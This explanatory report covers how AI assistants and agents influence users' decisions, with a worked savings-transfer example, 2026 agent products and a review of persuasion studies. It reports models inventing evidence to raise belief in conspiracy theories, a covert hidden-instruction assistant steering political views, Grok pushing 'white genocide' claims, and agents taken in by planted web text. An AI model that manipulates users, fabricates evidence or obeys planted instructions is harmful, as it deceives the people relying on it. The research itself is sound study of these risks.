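# How AI assistants influence users' decisions and act on their behalf

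## What does it mean for an AI system to take part in a person's decision?

An AI assistant is an AI system that people talk to in ordinary language. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best known. People ask assistants about symptoms, election candidates, laptops and pensions, and the answers influence what they believe, buy and do. An agent is an assistant that can also act in other systems, for example by logging in to an account, making a payment or sending a message.

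In early 2025, OpenAI offered advice and action as separate products. Deep research gathered information and wrote reports, while Operator could scroll, click and type on websites. That July the company merged them, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* described the result as a natural evolution of both. An agent that can both advise and act may take part in a decision from the user's first thought to the finished transaction. By contrast, a newspaper's money column can change a reader's mind about savings accounts but can't open one, and a standing order moves money every month but offers no advice.

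### From belief to bank transfer

In an invented case, a woman keeps $8,000 in a savings account that pays 0.1% a year. She asks her AI assistant whether she could earn more. It recommends an account at another bank that pays 4%, and she agrees. The assistant, which is also an agent, logs in to her old bank, moves $6,000 and forwards a document that the new bank wants as proof of address. The $6,000 now earns $240 a year instead of $6, so she gains about $234 a year.

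A decision chain runs from belief to choice to permission to action. An AI system may influence or carry out any of these steps, and in this case it took part in all four.

Her belief changes first. She had assumed that all savings accounts pay next to nothing, and now she thinks that one pays 4%. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation means doing so by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. If the assistant showed her the rate, the terms and the bank's own page, it persuaded her. This step can go wrong even if nobody intends harm. The 4% may be an introductory rate that drops back to 0.1% after three months, which would cut her gain from $234 to less than $60. The comparison may also be poor even though every sentence is true, because the system looked at five banks and a sixth pays 4.5%.

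She needs to know more than the rate to decide what to do with the money. Suppose she owes $6,000 on a credit card at 20%. Paying off the card would save her roughly $1,200 a year, about five times what the new account brings in. An assistant that never asked about debts would have given her accurate information and still steered her to the worse choice. The card company Visa found failures of this kind in autumn 2026, when it sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) that only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper. Many of the agents misread what the shopper wanted or didn't know what to ask, such as whether a television would work for games.

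Permission is easy to overlook because a person can seem to give it just by making a choice. The woman said yes to a recommendation, and the agent treated that as permission to log in, move $6,000 and send out a document with her address on it. Perhaps she meant all of that, but she may equally have meant that the account sounded good and she would look at it properly on Sunday. She also didn't specify how much of the $8,000 to move or how long the permission would last, so the agent might still have access to her account next spring.

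An AI agent can make ordinary mistakes when it carries out a decision, such as entering the wrong account number or attaching a full tax return when one page of an electricity bill would have been enough. It can also mistake text planted in a web page for an instruction. A bank can sometimes reverse a transfer, but nobody can undo the disclosure once a stranger has read the tax return.

Every check near the end of the chain can miss a mistake made near the start. If the woman believes a false rate, she will sincerely approve the transfer, the agent will move exactly $6,000, and the bank's records will show no error. Sometimes the advice is excellent but the agent sends the money to the wrong account. Whether she got good advice and whether the agent did what she asked are therefore separate questions, and evidence on one is of little use in answering the other.

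### Acting on someone's behalf

The woman in the example is the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts. She delegates when she hands the task, with some power to act, to someone or something else. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) applies a more exact legal notion of delegation to software. In contract law, a delegator passes a duty to a delegate, and a third party, the obligee, is entitled to have it performed. The savings transfer fits this only loosely, since nobody had a right to her $6,000, but the idea that a delegation comes with terms still applies. In one of the paper's examples, an employee lets an agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the company's network. The woman's terms might have been "up to $6,000, to this bank, today", but she specifies none of them if she only says yes.

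(Ibrahim and Li use "principal" as computer security people generally do, for whoever makes a request, human or software. The older sense, the person whose business it is, is the one that matters when asking whose wishes the agent should follow.)

When the agent reaches the bank's website, the bank must establish who or what is making the request (authentication) and what that party may do (authorisation). If the agent types in the woman's own password, the bank authenticates her and authorises everything she could do herself, including emptying the account, and it cannot tell that she is asleep. Software can avoid this by using an access token, a credential that lets it use an account within set limits without the password.

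*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that verifying an agent's identity with a credential cannot guarantee how it will behave, because the same AI model can respond differently to the same input. Checking the agent's identity and permissions also doesn't verify the information behind its request. A bank can correctly confirm both and still not know whether the 4% was real.

### What people use in late 2026

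People already commonly ask AI assistants for advice. About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), and many of them use it to compare products and decide what to buy. In February, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. More than 200 million people a month ask it about budgets, investments and other financial matters, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026).

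The same May announcement introduced the closest real equivalent of the savings example. Users in the United States can link their accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions through Plaid, a company that connects bank accounts to other software. ChatGPT can then see balances, transactions, investments and debts, and base its advice on them. This would solve the credit-card problem above, provided the woman had linked her card. ChatGPT cannot change anything in the accounts, so the product covers belief and choice but not action. OpenAI first offered it to subscribers on its expensive Pro plan, and by October was extending it to free users in the United States, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The Next Web reported that the search company Perplexity had added the same kind of link for paying users a day before OpenAI.

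Agents that carry out tasks are newer. OpenAI launched its "dots" on 29 September 2026. A dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. It might, for example, watch for a rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. By December, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, a dot can, with permission, fill in website logins stored in the user's password manager. In the United States it can also check out at a shop, though the user still approves every purchase. According to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus*, it can also book a restaurant table, order groceries or write an email in the user's name, drawing on more than 10,000 add-ons.

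Meta released a competing agent called Muse on 8 September, and Anthropic followed with a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (2026). Muse is free where it is available. A dot requires a paid ChatGPT plan, and the $20-a-month plan has been enough since 2 December. More than 100 million ChatGPT users pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. That figure is a rough upper limit on how many people could have a dot, and far fewer may actually use one.

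In shopping, people use AI for advice far more than they let it buy for them. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Actual delegation is even rarer. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers in 2026 used AI to choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150. The first figure is a share of shoppers and the second a share of orders, so they aren't directly comparable, but that difference can't explain so large a gap. Some of the gap probably reflects limited availability more than distrust. OpenAI's payment feature was two weeks old on Black Friday and open only to Pro subscribers in the United States.

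### When the adviser also holds the keys

Companies intend AI assistants to act as well as answer questions. OpenAI's finance announcement states this aim and gives the example of a user who asks for a credit card recommendation, learns the odds of approval and submits the application, all inside ChatGPT.

Ten years ago, the woman might have read about the 4% rate in a newspaper, then looked up the bank, filled in a form, found her proof of address and logged in to make the transfer. Most of these steps were tedious, but they gave her several chances to notice that the rate was introductory or to remember the credit card. When one system both recommends and executes, those chances can disappear without anyone having decided to remove them. Even if she reviews the switch before it goes through, the summary she sees may well come from the system that recommended it and have the same omissions.

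OpenAI has kept a pause before purchases, in which the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and confirms with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). The scan is good evidence that the right person approved the payment, but much weaker evidence that she reconsidered whether to buy. The pause may also be temporary. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Users would then reconsider when setting the limits, but possibly not before any particular purchase.

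The May announcement includes a sample ChatGPT answer for someone who wants to save more. Its tips include waiting 48 hours before larger purchases and removing saved cards from shopping apps. This is reasonable advice that works by adding a delay between wanting something and paying for it. Yet six months later, the same company launched a wallet that lets an agent pay with a saved card.

Delay can also cost money. A person who never gets round to the forms loses $234 a year, so an agent that completes them for her does her a service. Human brokers have long both advised clients and acted for them, and many clients are glad of it. The importance of the lost pause between advice and action depends on how strongly the advice influenced her and how often such advice is wrong, both of which can be measured.

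### Two units for measuring influence

Studies of influence mostly report their results in percentage points or in standard deviations.

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. Suppose that 20 of every 100 savers switch banks when left alone, and 30 of every 100 switch after talking to an assistant. The rise is 10 percentage points. It is also a rise of 50%, because 10 is half of 20, and the second figure sounds much more impressive. The two measures can differ widely, as they do for the woman's interest rate, where going from 0.1% to 4% adds 3.9 percentage points and multiplies the rate by forty.

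In many experiments, participants instead give a rating, say from 0 to 100, and the scales differ between experiments. To compare results, researchers divide the change in the average rating by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. If four savers rate their willingness to switch at 40, 40, 60 and 60, the average is 50 and each answer is 10 points away from it. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance, so here it is 10. If a conversation then raises the group's average from 50 to 52, the effect is 2 points, or 0.2 standard deviations.

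In a large group whose answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle to above about 58% of the people who had no such conversation. But an effect can look large in standard deviations partly because people mostly agreed to begin with. If the four savers had answered 20, 20, 80 and 80, the standard deviation would have been 30, and the same 2-point shift would have been only about 0.07 standard deviations.

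A bad comparison is misleading with either unit. According to Wahba, Walmart reported in 2026 that customers who used its shopping assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than the average customer. Sparky may have persuaded them to spend more, or people with long shopping lists may be more likely to open an assistant. An experiment can separate these explanations by randomly assigning customers to talk to the assistant or not, so that the two groups differ only by chance before the conversation starts.

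## How persuasive is a chatbot in conversation, and why?

In experiments, a ten-minute text conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade shifts people's political opinions by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Expert human persuaders shift opinions less in the same text-chat format. Most of the effect disappears within months, and the techniques that make a chatbot more persuasive also tend to make it less accurate.

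The largest body of evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), which reports three experiments in the United Kingdom with 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The paper's figure of 76,977 participants counts responses from 42,357 different people, some of whom took part more than once. That is still a very large sample for this kind of research.

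### Measuring a change of mind

Participants first rated how far they agreed with three statements of one political position, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. They then exchanged messages with a model instructed to argue for that position. Conversations could run from two to ten turns and lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Afterwards participants rated the same statements again. Hackenburg and colleagues compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, adjusting for each person's first ratings.

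Reading a persuasive text also changes people's opinions, but less than a conversation does. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted it 2.9 points more than the message did. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message shifted opinion by 6.9 points, and the conversation's effect was 3.6 points larger.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

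The study found that further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and better prompting by up to 27%. These are relative increases, so the changes in points are much smaller.

A prompt is the written instructions a model receives before the conversation. Models moved opinion by 8.3 points when the prompt was only "Be as persuasive as you can", and by 10.6 points, 27% more, when they were instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence. Other prompts used techniques from well-known theories of persuasion, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or drawing out the listener's views before arguing. None of these worked as well as the instruction to supply facts, and appealing to moral values and drawing out views first did worse than the basic prompt.

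After a language model has learned from a vast amount of text, developers train it further to behave in particular ways. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of further training for persuasion. Teaching models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no detectable gain. The other method worked. It used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations, to predict how much a reply would change the reader's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The 51% figure probably refers to a small Llama model that anyone can download. According to the study's July 2025 preprint, this method raised that model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger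 commercial product.

| Change | Gain in points | Starting effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, same size, different further training | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive draft, downloadable models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive draft, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
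| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is larger than the roughly 3.2 points the researchers would expect to gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They could not see what OpenAI had changed. A company can evidently make its assistant much more persuasive through an ordinary update, whether or not it means to.

Personalisation had surprisingly little effect, given the public worry about it since the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The models received participants' starting opinions and written reasons, and in some conditions also details such as age, education and party, but no version added as much as 1 point. The models did not have a year of chat history or a linked bank account, so the result may not carry over to an assistant that has both.

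### The number of factual claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the successful techniques all increase information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, such as statistics or dates. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when its prompt asked for facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Selecting persuasive drafts also raised the number of claims, especially in the downloadable models, where it increased persuasion the most.

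This is only partial evidence that the claims do the persuading. Participants were randomly assigned to a model, to a prompt, and to whether the model received personal information about them, so differences between those groups are causal. The facts prompt therefore caused larger changes in opinion than the basic prompt, and it also caused the model to make more claims. But the researchers did not randomise the number of claims. A prompt that asks for facts may also make a model write at greater length or sound more expert, and either could account for some of the effect. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts is 0.77, with an uncertainty interval from 0.09 (almost no relationship) to 0.99 (an almost perfect one). The researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions, and 75% among the commercial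 models.

### More claims, and more false ones

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers for a sample of claims. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

Some methods of making the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. With the facts prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Selecting the most persuasive drafts lowered the downloadable models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Imitation training raised their accuracy by almost 5 points but did not make them more persuasive.

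The evidence doesn't support the idea that lies persuade better than facts. Conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. They also told one large model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that has to keep producing claims may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker ones.

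The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such a system would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation in the experiments had between five and six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

### Against debaters and canvassers

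These results don't show whether a person could do just as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. A website randomly matched each participant with an AI model, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that talked about something unrelated to politics. Participants did not learn whether their partner was human. In the first three of four experiments, the subject was one of ten British policy positions.

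The human persuaders were chosen for their skill and had a financial incentive to do well. The researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth back. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who voted on which issues to debate and spent about eight paid hours on research. They also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. The best performer in each of these groups won £1,000.

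| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader clearly beat the AI either. The highest individual estimate, for a debater who had received coaching, was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in the same experiments. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

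In two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, studied their old scored transcripts, and looked up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more facts. They also did 1 point better, but a difference that small could be chance.

When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words in under a second, while a debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54. With them, the number of checkable claims in the AI's conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants also said they had learned less and found the arguments weaker, but their ratings of how well the AI understood them dropped only about half as much.

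Hackenburg and colleagues take this as further evidence that the number of claims explains persuasiveness, and much of the data fits. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims predicts almost 90% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once they adjusted for it, the AI had no clear advantage over humans. But slowing the AI changed length, delay and the number of claims together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Coaching raised the debaters' output by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was only about as persuasive. Either the debaters' individual claims were more persuasive, or something besides the number of claims affected the result.

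Accuracy seems to have made little difference to participants. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Persuading people to give money

The fourth experiment used real money because moving a slider on a survey requires no sacrifice. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

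Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, giving away part of an unexpected pound is very different from setting up a monthly payment. The canvassers also had to type, although their job depends on talking to people, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the result might differ in speech or face to face. It might also differ for persuaders the listener already knows, such as a friend or a family doctor.

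### Why earlier research found a tie

Taken together, the evidence in 2025 suggested that AI and humans persuade about equally well. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared the two directly. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, which is indistinguishable from zero.

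The results behind that average varied far more between studies than chance would produce. The studies also differed greatly from the later contest. Of their 12 comparisons, seven had participants read a single message, usually of under 200 words, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are old by the standards of this field. The contest used newer models, with a prompt that had already outperformed seven others. When a human and an AI are both limited to a short message, the AI can't benefit from being able to write five times as much in a fraction of the time. The tie between coached debaters and the slowed AI also suggests that this ability helps the AI persuade people.

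Hölbling and colleagues tried to estimate how model, subject and format affected the results. When they considered all three together, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was about half a standard deviation lower in single messages than in conversations. This agrees with the later experiments, but the evidence is weak because they estimated five effects from 12 data points. The same analysis ranked GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe, and the researchers warn that the analysis may be fitting noise.

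### Candidates and ballot measures

Chatbots have less effect on the choice between well-known politicians. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in December 2025 on experiments they ran before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two, chosen at random. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

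*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, reports that three rounds of messages moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100. Political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The chatbots were more persuasive with people who opposed the candidate than with people who already agreed, and when they discussed policy instead of personality. Nature Asia reports similar effects in Canada, where the chatbots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, where they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

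The same team tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs and found an effect of more than 10 points. The difference is most likely due to how much people already knew. By late 2024, few American voters lacked information about Trump, but many had probably never thought about psychedelics policy. This would fit earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which voters were easier to persuade with information about candidates they knew less well.

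Here, too, supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of a chatbot's success, though some of what the chatbots presented as fact was wrong. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those on the other side, even though both had the same instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven. If so, a chatbot with neutral instructions could still misinform one side's voters more than the other's.

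### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested persuasion on claims that are mostly false, whereas people can reasonably disagree about candidates and drug laws. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it, which had to be between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. There was no control group, because earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who chatted with an AI about something else.

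In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The standard version had nearly the same effect, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, and the standard version's safeguards did not prevent this. One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After a conversation full of fabricated evidence, their belief rose from 49 to 99.

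Participants then read that the AI had probably given them false information, and in a second conversation an AI corrected the false claims one by one. For the person who had reached 99, belief dropped to 10. On average, belief fell by 19 points in the first experiment and ended about 6 points below its original level. But this correction was immediate, personal and compulsory. Someone who hears a false claim from a chatbot at home may never get a correction, or may get one a year later.

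In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.0 points when arguing against them, almost as much as before, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when assigned to argue for them. The second effect shrank partly because, about 15% of the time, the model couldn't make the case honestly and either declined to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as before.

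The remaining effect is harder to prevent. Under the new instruction, 5.9% of the model's claims for conspiracy theories were false, down from 22.8%, but it still moved people towards theories that were nearly all untrue. It did this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Checking each statement separately won't catch these omissions, just as checking five banks' savings rates won't show that a sixth bank pays more.

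Newer models differed widely in their effect on belief when Costello and colleagues allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, against 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. A capable model can evidently refuse such instructions, but in early 2026 most did not.

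The truth still had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. In the fourth experiment, participants were also asked to write a social media post and say whether they would share it. After conversations against the theory, the share who would publicly post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. Conversations in favour raised that share by 9 points at most, which could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they half believe in private.

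People who trusted AI more shifted their views further in both directions, while frequent AI users were more resistant to persuasion. Age and political identity made no reliable difference.

### When there are few facts to offer

Chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories about events so recent that little is known about them, which should be hard if persuasion depends on the supply of facts. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, conversations with an AI lowered participants' belief in their own conspiracy theories by about 7 points compared with a chat about something else. A plain list of the known facts lowered belief much less.

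After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging patience, asking questions and recommending reliable sources. A chatbot can therefore persuade people effectively by supplying facts, but it can also persuade them without many facts.

### How much of the effect lasts

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the *Science* experiments retained 36% to 42% of the original shift in their views. In the American election experiment, about a third of the shift remained after a month.

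The contest with human experts has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of the people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

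So a single conversation has a small but real effect, and politeness towards the researchers can't easily explain a shift that lasts for months. But people talk to their assistants many times, and these experiments can't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or wear off. Participants were also paid. Most continued past the two turns required for payment, but it is unclear how many people would choose to spend ten minutes debating housing policy with a chatbot without being paid.

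## How much do chatbots change minds in everyday use?

On political questions, chatbots seem to change minds much less in everyday use than in experiments that pay people to talk with a persuasive chatbot. In an eight-week field experiment in 2026, a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views moved those views about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation did.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment motivated by the fear that a company could change what its chatbot tells millions of people. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began making claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The episode shows that a widely used chatbot can suddenly start pushing a political claim, but not that anyone came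 to believe it. Such abrupt changes of subject are also easy to notice. The experiment tested how much a subtler attempt could change people's political views.

### An assistant with a hidden opinion

The researchers emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled to use an assistant built for the study. It resembled ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and voice, and ran on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it and earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip.

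Velez and colleagues then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the 1,422 people in the covert group used an assistant with a secret instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. For people with no view, the researchers picked a side at random. A control group of 1,106 used the ordinary assistant. The 632 people in the overt group also used the ordinary assistant, but their final survey included one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

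Basic income was a favourable topic for the chatbot because few Americans have a settled opinion on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, taxes or automation. But the assistant's instructions allowed it to raise the policy at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. Participants earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

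The final survey had three questions about basic income, each with a five-point scale. The covert group moved 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points, towards the side the assistant argued for. The overt group moved 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the researchers estimate that eight weeks of covert persuasion would shift the result among users by 1 percentage point, and the overt conversation would shift it by 21. The covert effect is barely statistically significant, with an uncertainty interval from zero to 0.069 standard deviations. The researchers detected no effect in any of the seven earlier weekly surveys.

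### Few openings and short messages

Only 60% of the covert group had a conversation with the assistant in which basic income came up, but the group's average includes the other 40% too. After five weeks the figure was only a third, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested economic questions on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

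Looking only at the people who heard the argument would be misleading, because those who talk to a chatbot about jobs and taxes may differ from those who don't. Dividing the whole group's average effect by the share who heard the argument avoids this problem, assuming the instruction had no effect on the 40% who never encountered the topic. The average effect on the other 60% is then 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still only about a sixth of the overt effect.

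The calculation assumes that the instruction could change minds only through those conversations. This seems reasonable, since someone who never saw basic income mentioned had little else to react to. But the 60% includes some people whose assistant mentioned the policy without clearly arguing its side. Velez and colleagues instead count only people who heard the assigned argument. The instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points among people who took the final survey, which gives an effect of 0.068, about a fifth of the overt effect.

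So lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Correcting for it doubles the covert effect, but a fivefold difference remains. Length probably explains some of the rest. Covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the overt chat, so they had little room for the facts that seem to make chatbots persuasive.

Timing may matter as much. The overt group answered immediately after the conversation, while someone in the covert group might have last heard the argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the survey, the corrected effect was 0.14, about twice the overall figure. That comparison isn't randomised, so it is only suggestive. The researchers planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first covert effect was so small. So nobody knows how much of the 0.36 effect would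 have lasted.

Compared with the control group, the covert group rated the assistant as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were 0.12, 0.13 and 0.11 standard deviations. They are small, but each is more than three times the change in opinion, so covert persuasion is a poor strategy for a company. But trust in the assistant did not measurably fall, and the covert group sent about as many messages as everyone else, though the weekly payment may have kept some of them using it.

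### When the user is already on the subject

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a shorter one about social media and mental health, with 4,423 participants. They randomly gave each participant's assistant one of two hidden instructions and paid participants to discuss social media with it. Under one instruction, the assistant argued that social media is good for mental health, did not bring up any harms and steered web searches towards favourable sources. Under the other, it gave a balanced account.

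The slanted version left people 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media than the balanced one did. The difference fell to 0.101 after three weeks and to about 0.03 after nine, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on beliefs about scientific consensus faded more slowly than the effects on other beliefs. After eight weeks, people who had used the slanted version were still less likely to think that scientists agree social media is harmful.

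| Attempt at persuasion | Time of measurement | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Covert mentions of basic income, whole group | End of the eight weeks | 0.034 |
| Covert mentions of basic income, corrected for exposure | End of the eight weeks | 0.068 |
| Slanted answers about social media | While the instruction was active | 0.168 |
| Slanted answers about social media | Three weeks later | 0.101 |
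| Overt conversation about basic income | Immediately afterwards | 0.36 |

The topics and comparison groups differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that a hidden slant is more effective when the user is already discussing the subject, because the chatbot doesn't have to find a way to bring it up and can spend the whole answer on it. The figures don't measure how people react when they raise a topic for their own reasons, since these participants were paid to raise it. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be unusually engaged, and such people's views tend to be the hardest to change.

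### Do laboratory results overstate the danger?

Laboratory experiments measure how far a persuasive conversation moves people, but not how often such conversations happen. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is modest, even though AI writes almost for free, because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

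Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects in the 2026 US midterm elections and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because advertisements aren't conversations and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect. Tadepalli's evidence from foreign influence operations is stronger. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, which limited how many people they could persuade.

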